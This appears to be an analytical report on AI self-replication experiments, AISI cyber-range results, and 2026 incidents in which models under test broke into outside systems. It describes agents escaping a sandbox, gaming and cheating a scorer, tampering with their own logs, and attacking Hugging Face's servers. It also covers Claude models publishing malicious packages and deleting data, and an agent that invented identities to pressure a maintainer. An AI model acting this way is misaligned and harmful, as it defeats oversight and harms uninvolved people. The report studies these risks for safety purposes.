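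The second experiment tested whether an agent could spread across devices. The researchers built a closed network of eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices, placed an agent on one, and told it to find the others and set up a working model on each (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight devices in four of five trials and, according to 华尔街见闻, seven in the fifth. Three smaller models, Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3-Coder-Next, did not get a working model onto any device (林, 2026, *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*).

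GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server and installed Llama 3.1 8B on the devices instead of copying itself, because it was too large for them. The researchers' own software checked each new installation and then started the agent for the next step, as 林 describes. The Llama models answered requests but did not direct the spread. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread.

Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Linux distribution Rocky Linux, made several such objections in remarks on X that Nolan quoted. He complained that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and denied that anything in it amounted to self-replication, hacking or agency. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo, a journalist at The Register. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the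 Wharton business school, took the post more favourably, as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Kurtzer is right that the network test did not show self-replication, at least under the working definition. He is also right that the agents did not choose to spread, since the researchers told them to, but a test of capability doesn't require that choice. His point about hacking is weaker. The imitation devices had a maintenance interface that anyone could use without logging in, which is why Zhou and Freeman called their results an upper bound. But some real Android TV boxes leave the factory with the same interface open. 林 cites an August 2026 analysis by Unit 42, a security company's research team, which found that the people behind the Kimwolf network had used this weakness to take over devices. In this respect the test models cheap TV boxes fairly well, though it is a poor model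 of a bank's network.

Zhou and Freeman were more careful than the writers of some headlines. They wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). They expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their past rate, and The Dispute Index notes that they called this a rough estimate. Matching GLM-5.2 would not be enough, because the same small model would also have to direct the attack while running, very slowly, on the devices it had taken over. If installing a copy took 20,000 tokens of reasoning and commands (an invented figure), the linked TV boxes would need about 14 hours just to generate them.

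Nolan reported that when small models left notes for later copies about what went wrong, success at the installation task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights did not change, so the gain came entirely from the notes. Copies with identical weights can therefore get better at a task as they spread. The 84% is the best figure for any later generation, so the typical improvement may have been smaller. Defenders who found the notes would have a record of how the copies worked.

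### Whether models are too large to spread unnoticed

The most common practical objection to these experiments is that models are very large. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, a security expert named Watkins said that copying a full language model "is not like copying a small worm across a network". Moving hundreds of gigabytes across a company's monitored network would probably look suspicious. Watkins considered self-replication infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos because of the resources it would need.

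The strength of this objection depends on the model's size. The table shows how long different models would take to send over a fast office connection (one gigabit per second) and a slow home connection (20 megabits per second) if nothing else used the line. Some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to Nolan, and the first row assumes one byte per weight, about the same as in the copy of Qwen3.5-122B that Palisade used.

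| What has to move | Size | Fast connection | Slow connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A frontier model with 5 trillion weights | About 5,000 GB | 11 hours | 23 days |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 13 hours |
| A compressed model with 1 billion weights | 0.77 GB | 6 seconds | 5 minutes |
| The text files that define an OpenClaw agent | About 0.00005 GB | Under a second | Under a second |

Watkins's objection is clearly right for the largest models, because few machines could run a stolen copy and a transfer that lasts for hours gives the developer time to stop it. For a model like Qwen3.5-122B, the objection holds in an ordinary office, where a 119-gigabyte transfer would stand out, but it is weaker in a company that transfers models every day.

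Size is mostly not an obstacle to copying small models. A home router does not normally raise an alarm over a download of less than a gigabyte, about the size of a film. A larger model can be divided so that no single device receives more than a small part of it, as Zhou and Freeman did with the TV boxes. But they divided the model themselves, and an agent would have to learn to do that unaided. *Personality self-replicators* puts the text files in the last row at roughly 50 kilobytes, so size is no obstacle to an agent that copies only these files.

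A better version of the objection is that no model has been both small enough to spread unnoticed and good enough to manage it. For example, Saxton put a compressed model with 1 billion weights on the small computer that controls the lights in his house, and gave it three rules and a list of three devices. The model kept the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Models with up to 26 billion weights also failed completely in Zhou and Freeman's network test.

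But Palisade's results make it hard to set a size below which models can't copy themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is about the same size as the Gemma model that failed in Zhou and Freeman's test, produced working replicas in a third of the runs it did not refuse. However, it had a standard server with a powerful processor, which was easier to work with than the imitation TV boxes Gemma faced. Qwen3.5-35B never produced a replica, while its successor Qwen3.6-35B, which has the same number of weights, succeeded in 13% of runs. The sample is small, but it suggests that a newer model can gain the ability without being larger.

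Spreading also takes less bandwidth and computing power if not every infected machine needs its own copy of the model. Guan and colleagues' experimental worm ran open-weight models on some of the computers it had taken over and used others only to spread further. Only a few machines in such a network need good processors. Defenders who watch only for large transfers would see the machines that receive a model and miss the others.

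## Tests of whether a model can break into a network

Palisade's targets each had one easily exploited flaw, so its replication tests are weak evidence of whether a model could break into a network that its owner had tried to secure. Researchers test this on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack or defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a series of range results in 2026. In March, the best model it had tested got about halfway through an attack on a weakly defended network. By December, two models had broken into a much more secure network in every run they finished.

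### How a range test works

AISI's test range The Last Ones imitates a company's network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and would take a human about 20 hours. The testers tell the model to attack and let it work without help. AISI's ranges begin "at the point of initial network access", so the model doesn't have to find its own way in from the internet.

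The model's score is the number of the 32 steps it completes, and it solves the range only if it completes them all. In April 2026 each run of the leading models could use up to 100 million tokens. The performance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still improving near that limit, and AISI expected it to improve further with more tokens. A score therefore depends partly on how much the tester spends on tokens, and an attacker with more money might get further with the same model.

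The test network had no security staff or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off an alert in a real company.

### Single flaws and whole networks

Before AISI built its own ranges, it adapted public "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that these were too simple and unrealistic for advanced AI systems and represented defensive monitoring poorly. The ranges AISI was using a year later also represented defensive monitoring poorly.

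A challenge usually tests one skill, while a range tests whether a model can use many skills in sequence. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, but it finished The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts. As with replication, small chances of failure at each step compound. A model with a 94% chance of completing each of 32 independent steps will complete all of them about 14% of the time (0.94^32). At 99% per step, that rises to about 72%.

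Tests on single flaws also go out of date quickly. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the software company noze reports that OpenAI's model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of this kind, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The model may have done better on the older flaws because it had read about them during training. Either way, the perfect score is weak evidence of how the model would do against a flaw that nobody has written about.

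A model's failure on a range is hard to interpret. As The Decoder pointed out, a model may fail because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep to a plan over a long attack. It may also get stuck before it reaches the part the range was built to test. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computers of Cooling Tower, AISI's simulation of an industrial control system, so its failure was poor evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

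### The first two ranges

In March 2026 AISI reported results for seven models on these two ranges, which the wiki article *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities* summarises. Claude Opus 4.6 did best on The Last Ones, completing an average of 15.6 steps at about £65 an attempt. The article calls this a sixfold improvement over 18 months, but the steps are not equally hard, so skill may not have grown sixfold. Opus 4.6 completed between 11 and 22 steps per run.

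In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, completing all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across the ten, so the seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18, just over halfway.

*AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) compares the model unfavourably with a human expert. At three successes in ten, an attacker would need three or four runs to get one success, which Bowley priced at $2,900 to $3,500. Bowley estimated that an expert would do the job reliably in 14 hours for about $1,750 to $2,625. But AISI estimates 20 hours, which would cost about $2,500 to $3,800 at the same hourly rates. On AISI's estimate, the model already cost about as much as the expert, although it was less reliable.

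OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish the range, in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that some sceptics argued Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos, because GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, but not to be less worried, because it means that two companies had models with this ability instead of one.

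Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reported that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. No model had finished Cooling Tower before. The rise from three to six on The Last Ones could be luck, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%. But models were now finishing both ranges, so AISI needed a harder one.

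### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its next major range, Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*. The network follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. The most important change from the earlier ranges is that the builders did not plant a way in, so a model could no longer count on there being a weakness to find.

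AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models compromised the network in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra finished 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

| Range | Model | Runs that solved it |
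|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, May version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

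Twelve successes in twelve runs give a 95% confidence interval of about 76% to 100% for the success rate, so luck is not a plausible explanation. Constantin adds that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

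GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Bowley's objection about cost does not hold for GPT-6.2 Astra, because $168 would buy about an hour of a human expert's time at the rates Bowley used, and there were no failed runs to pay for.

Three conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI tested the models without their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

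Testing without safeguards is the right way to measure capability, and it also shows roughly what someone could do with stolen weights. The set-up error is a more serious flaw because the extra access may have saved the models some of the hardest work. But if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same extra access, its failures show that the access alone was not enough to succeed.

### What the results mean for real networks

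Zero Energy is good evidence that a model can compromise a carefully built network that nobody is monitoring. It is much weaker evidence about a network with an alert security team, because the models never had to avoid detection.

Other tests suggest that the models are weakest at hiding. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on separate tasks and published the scores in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The model succeeded on 100% of the network attack tasks and 52% of the evasion tasks, compared with 94% and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models may therefore be improving less against defended networks than their results on undefended ranges suggest. A range can also reveal a difference between models that single tasks barely show. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only six percentage points lower on the network attack tasks, but it never solved Zero Energy.

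Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against "fully hardened targets". The same model compromised AISI's hardened network 11 times. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the two organisations used different targets, and AISI's network had no defenders and AISI gave the model extra access. Together, the results suggest that building a network to good practice no longer guarantees that it will keep a model out, while some stronger defences still do.

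Defenders also have to be quick, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took less than a day, while Mandiant's median time to detect an intrusion is 10 days. Monitoring would help only if someone noticed the alert and acted on it within hours, so a small firm with nobody on duty at night is, in practice, much like AISI's undefended range.

Attacks on real networks in late 2026 were less sophisticated than the attack on Zero Energy. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen this rise since September, but that the attackers had exploited no new weaknesses. The agency attributed the rise largely to widely available attack software, used with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The Last Ones is therefore a better guide than Zero Energy to the current danger for an organisation that neglects basic security.

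Zero Energy may be a better guide to what comes next. The Decoder reported that open-weight models were about seven months behind the best closed ones on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 had reached roughly the level of Claude Opus 4.5. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027, and anyone could run it without safeguards. This is a rough projection, and when AISI measured the gap earlier in 2026, it warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

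The NCSC responded to the December results without waiting for a test with defenders. Its *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) describes AI progress as changing "the risk calculus for all organisations". That is reasonable advice, because securing a network takes time and a test with defenders could well show that models can still break in.

### Skill and violation

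AISI owned the range and told the model to attack it, so solving it is not an intrusion and the World Economic Forum's ban on unauthorised access doesn't apply. Russell's ban on attempts might cover even an attack on a range if read literally, but then no regulator could test a system's hacking skill without making it break the rule.

A rule that forbids the ability, such as the Beijing line on seriously damaging cyberattacks, gives a different result. After the April tests, AISI judged that Mythos Preview could autonomously attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. A small company can lose a great deal of money in such an attack, so Mythos Preview arguably crossed the Beijing line then, and GPT-6.2 Astra crossed it more clearly. The lack of defenders does little to weaken this conclusion, because the line does not require the victim to be well protected.

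A developer could object that the ban applies to systems, and that the system it sells includes safeguards that AISI left out. This objection is partly valid for a closed model whose safeguards work, and a regulator should test that version too. It fails for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards, and for versions that the developer runs internally without safeguards. Safeguards also matter in the Global Call's example, because whether the release of a dangerous model is "uncontrolled" depends on how well they work.

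A high score changes what a developer has to prove. If a model can't get past the first few steps of The Last Ones, its developer can argue that the model isn't capable of a serious break-in. OpenAI can no longer argue this about GPT-6.2 Astra, which it rates "Critical" for cyber capability, so it has to show that the model won't break in or that something else will stop it.

A range score measures whether a model can break into a network, not how likely it is to try without permission. A model could solve Zero Energy every time and still refuse to touch a stranger's network, while a much weaker model might try to break into any computer that got in the way of its task. Permission covers only the range itself, and ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models went beyond their test environment.

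## Intrusions into real systems by models under test

OpenAI (21 July 2026), Anthropic (30 July) and AISI (4 August) each reported that models under test had attacked people or organisations with no part in the tests. Nobody had told the models to attack these outsiders, so the incidents are evidence about propensity as well as capability. They are weaker evidence about ordinary use, because in every test the models had been asked to hack something and were running without their usual cyber safeguards.

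### The test at OpenAI and its warning signs

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular software security flaw to retrieve a hidden text called a flag. The agents worked in separate sandboxes without direct internet access, and OpenAI did not intend them to communicate. They could install software through an internal service that the sandboxes shared.

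About 95% of the agents later involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been answered correctly by any of the company's models. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another, so a task that no model had solved was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. This may be partly because agents with hard tasks worked for longer and had more time to find other agents, since OpenAI also found that agents joined in more often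 when they could reason for longer.

ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. That would be about 270 to 360 tasks, which is more than 198. If the estimate is right, models must have got some of their correct answers by cheating.

On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note on the software service asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May agents had found a way through the service to the internet, and an internal team noticed some of this around then. On 26 June agents gained administrator access to the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced it to agents that were using the service as a message board and a route through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop.

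The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and restarted the tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the message board or understand how important the contact between agents was. But the responders had identified the board a week earlier.

### The attack on Hugging Face

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had judged its task impossible set up a new message board on the rebuilt service and asked for help. More than 50 agents were posting there within a few hours. METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.

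Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation that took part in the investigation, wrote that the agents developed a universal cheat within four hours (Greenblatt, 2026). It gave them the correct flag for any task. But the agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they expected.

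Agents divided the work among themselves, and one with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments. On 9 July, agents took control of a customer's test application on the cloud service Modal, which gave them a more convenient connection to the internet. On 10 July, an agent found publicly exposed login details for 14 Hugging Face users and shared them on the board.

The next morning an agent found a flaw that exposed private data on Hugging Face's servers. Others reproduced the attack, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. About 700 agents took part, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started.

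The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to OpenAI. They also downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. They went from a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

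Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July, but its defences were only part of the reason the attack ended. A large group of agents had stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, including all 11 that METR's analysis identified as the main coordinators. The investigators could not find out why.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July an alarm went off about OpenAI's own systems, which agents were still attacking. Staff investigating the alarm found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. On 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those logins after the break-in, and OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

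This sequence is a practical problem for Russell's proposal. A regulator can't withdraw a system until someone identifies it, and the victim couldn't do that alone. The developer had full records of what its agents had done, but it still took ten days from their first use of the exposed logins to connect them to the intrusion.

### Motives and refusals

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models had broken in to obtain solutions to the test. METR found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The table covers 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, each of which could have several reasons for taking part.

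| Reason in the agent's written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Explore in the hope of finding something useful | 44 |
| Carry out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Reset the software that the task told it to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

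METR's analysis classified about 60% of the agents as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because an AI model did the sorting and the investigators had no time to check it closely. Both groups were trying to pass the test, and neither investigation found that the agents set out to harm Hugging Face. Removing the answers from Hugging Face as a preventive measure would not have removed the main reason for attacking it, which was to get information about the scorer.

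OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training. Agents had sometimes earned rewards for getting round the limits of their environment, and such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. METR did not examine the training, so this explanation comes from OpenAI alone.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Another stopped because it had no authority to harm real infrastructure, but resumed when a fellow agent with no more authority than it had posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

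Some agents refused. One wrote that the others' actions were "clearly unethical. We won't." Another concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed away. A third case was less clear-cut. An agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset from a hacked system, and another vetoed the idea, calling it manipulation of a real person. The first agent obeyed, though both were using the hacked system or working with agents that were.

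Neither organisation gave a total for refusals. More than 90% of the 533 agents joined the attack, and some of the rest may have been busy rather than refusing. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts, each recording a single run, and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them did. Some agents tampered with the records of their own actions, mostly in small experiments aimed at fooling the automatic scorer.

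The refusals did little to protect Hugging Face, because other agents with the same weights went ahead. If each of 1,200 agents had a 99% chance of refusing (an invented figure), about 12 would take part, and a single agent had been enough to find and share the flaw. A developer who runs many copies at once therefore needs a far lower failure rate per copy than one who runs a single agent.

### Limits of the independent inquiry

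Greenblatt and two researchers from METR spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Almost all their evidence came from the week of 7 to 13 July. The two sides agreed that the investigation would cover seven questions about the agents' behaviour. It did not cover the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the company's response, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

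OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The investigators needed that access because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that these agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing, and it could not rule out that the reviewing agents had been deceptive. The investigators could not question the research model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

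The inquiry's strongest evidence is about who took part. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to their senders and concluded that the transcripts they had covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board. The figures of 1,200 and 700 are therefore fairly reliable. The findings on motive are less certain because they depend more on an AI model's interpretation of other agents' reasoning. Readers have to rely on the two companies' accounts of the damage to Hugging Face.

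### Anthropic's wrongly connected tests

Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. In each, Claude had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach before its announcement had not noticed the intrusion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

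In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in a group of transcripts the search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of training and testing. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious. The wider search is reassuring about the number of serious incidents, but it relied on Claude to recognise misconduct by Claude, and less serious cases may remain.

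All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The partner gave Claude a fictional target and mistakenly gave it internet access, which Claude's instructions ruled out.

This differs from an escape because Claude did not have to defeat a barrier to reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents did. An escape is evidence that a model can get past containment, whereas a test connected to the internet by mistake shows only what the model does once it is outside. The remedies also differ, because the right network settings would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, but OpenAI's agents got out of a network that was already set up as the company intended. How the model reached the internet makes no difference to the organisation it breaks into.

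When a test is mistakenly connected to real systems, it is also harder to tell what the model knew. An agent that breaks out of a test has to notice the barrier, but Claude could have mistaken any system it reached for part of the simulation. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in July when it described the incidents as closer to operational failures. In September it withdrew that judgement, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said.

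The four incidents varied a good deal:

- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it. The model used login details leaked from one of them to enter a real security company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target in four separate runs. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
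- **An internal research model** broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations, but stopped when it realised that they were real.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into other organisations' systems after it had tried and failed to abandon its task.

Anthropic considers the Mythos 5 case the most worrying. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite plenty of evidence that it wasn't. To test whether this belief explained the attack, Anthropic restarted the model at points in the transcript and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence that the network was real became clearer, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but attacked about as much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise that the system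 was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

The same method gave different results for the other two models. Opus 4.7 knew that the company was real but assumed that the test allowed the attack. It attacked much less often when Anthropic added hints that it had no authorisation. The research model had stopped in the original run but kept attacking in most reruns, so it may have stopped by chance.

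The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of the transcripts in the first search. That rate is weak evidence of how prone the models are to such behaviour, because most of the tests presumably didn't have both an open connection and a task with no permitted solution. When Anthropic recreated those conditions in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated, so they could behave differently on a real network.

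Anthropic says it found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the assigned task. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation, which will initially last eight weeks and can include transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. These terms are much broader than METR's at OpenAI.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, using seven models in 122 runs, and had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) draws the same distinction between this case and the company's own incidents. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

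AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, or 3%. These percentages may overstate the difference between the models, because the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent: one agent left accounts and files that later agents found and reused.

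Most of the activity came from one agent's attempt to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people to get them or their AI coding tools to run its code. The maintainer refused the change, and a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

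The test was partly to blame. Errors in some of the instructions led agents to believe that they could not solve the range without going beyond the task, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the range properly, so the errors do not fully explain its conduct.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which AISI published in October, replayed the incident in a simulation. It found that the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar but less marked results.

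Mythos 5 may have attacked in those situations because it cared too little about the harm, or because it went on assuming, while it worked on the task, that its targets were simulated. The second explanation is possible because the replay was a simulation, and Anthropic had found that Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. But the model's own answers about harm to real people favour the first. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model writes that it is in a simulation, because otherwise a model could excuse almost anything with a bad argument.

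### Which acts were intrusions

The table applies the working definition of intrusion, which depends on the owner's permission, to the main acts in the three cases.

| Act | Judgement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents leave notes on the software service | Not an intrusion | They used access that OpenAI had given them |
| The agents get through the service to the internet | Intrusion | They got past a barrier without permission |
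| The agents enter Hugging Face's servers | Intrusion | Hugging Face had not agreed |
| The agents use four exposed accounts on other services | Intrusion | Finding a password does not give permission to use it |
| The agents take over part of OpenAI's research network | Intrusion | OpenAI had closed that part to them |
| Claude uses the open internet connection | Not an intrusion | Nothing closed stood in its way |
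| Claude enters other organisations' systems in all four incidents | Intrusion | The owners had not agreed |
| Mythos 5 creates false identities on a public site | Not an intrusion by itself | Anyone can open an account, though the site forbids this use |
| Mythos 5 tries to get malicious code accepted and run | Attempt | It sought access by deception and failed |

The application on Modal is a borderline case because it accepted visitors without a password. Using it as its owner intended would not have been an intrusion, but the agent took control of the machine it ran on, which the owner had not opened to anyone. Modal's own platform was not affected.

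The act in the last row was a failed attempt, which would break Russell's rule but not the World Economic Forum's. Under the Forum's wording, Mythos 5 would have stayed within the limit only because a maintainer refused the code.

### Whether any model copied its own weights

Neither the three organisations nor METR reported that a model had copied its own weights, so the incidents are evidence of intrusion but not of self-replication. This negative finding is stronger in some cases than in others. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found nothing as serious as its four incidents. At OpenAI, agents gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July, six days after the period METR examined had ended, so the evidence for those days comes only from OpenAI.

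The agents found other ways to continue their work. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a larger computing budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to regain administrator access. No agent copied itself in either case, as OpenAI had started all of them. But if a developer had shut down only the first model, its tools would still have been available to the next one.

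The agents also did not consistently try to keep themselves running. Several agreed to experiments that could end their runs or ruin their chances of passing, because the results would help the others. METR describes one that had a large budget left and hesitated before it agreed. This does not fit the prediction that agents will copy themselves because they need to survive to finish their tasks. These agents could expect others to continue the work, so they had less reason to preserve themselves than an agent working alone would have.

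## Experiments on whether models do either unprompted

The models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outsiders without being told to, but they were taking hacking tests at the time. In a propensity experiment, researchers instead give the model an ordinary task and add a temptation or some pressure, such as a threat to shut it down. They never tell the model to copy itself or attack anything, so if it does copy itself, that is evidence of its own choice. The models in Palisade's and Fudan's tests copied themselves because the researchers told them to.

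A model's choice means little unless the model has a clear rule to break and, ideally, a permitted way to finish the task. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) uses seven office tasks designed this way. In one, an agent has to submit a computing job before a deadline. It can use its own account and request priority, or use a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it. Each task has eight versions, which vary conditions such as whether anyone is watching and whether the permitted route works. Software checks what the agent did to the machine, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's explanation.

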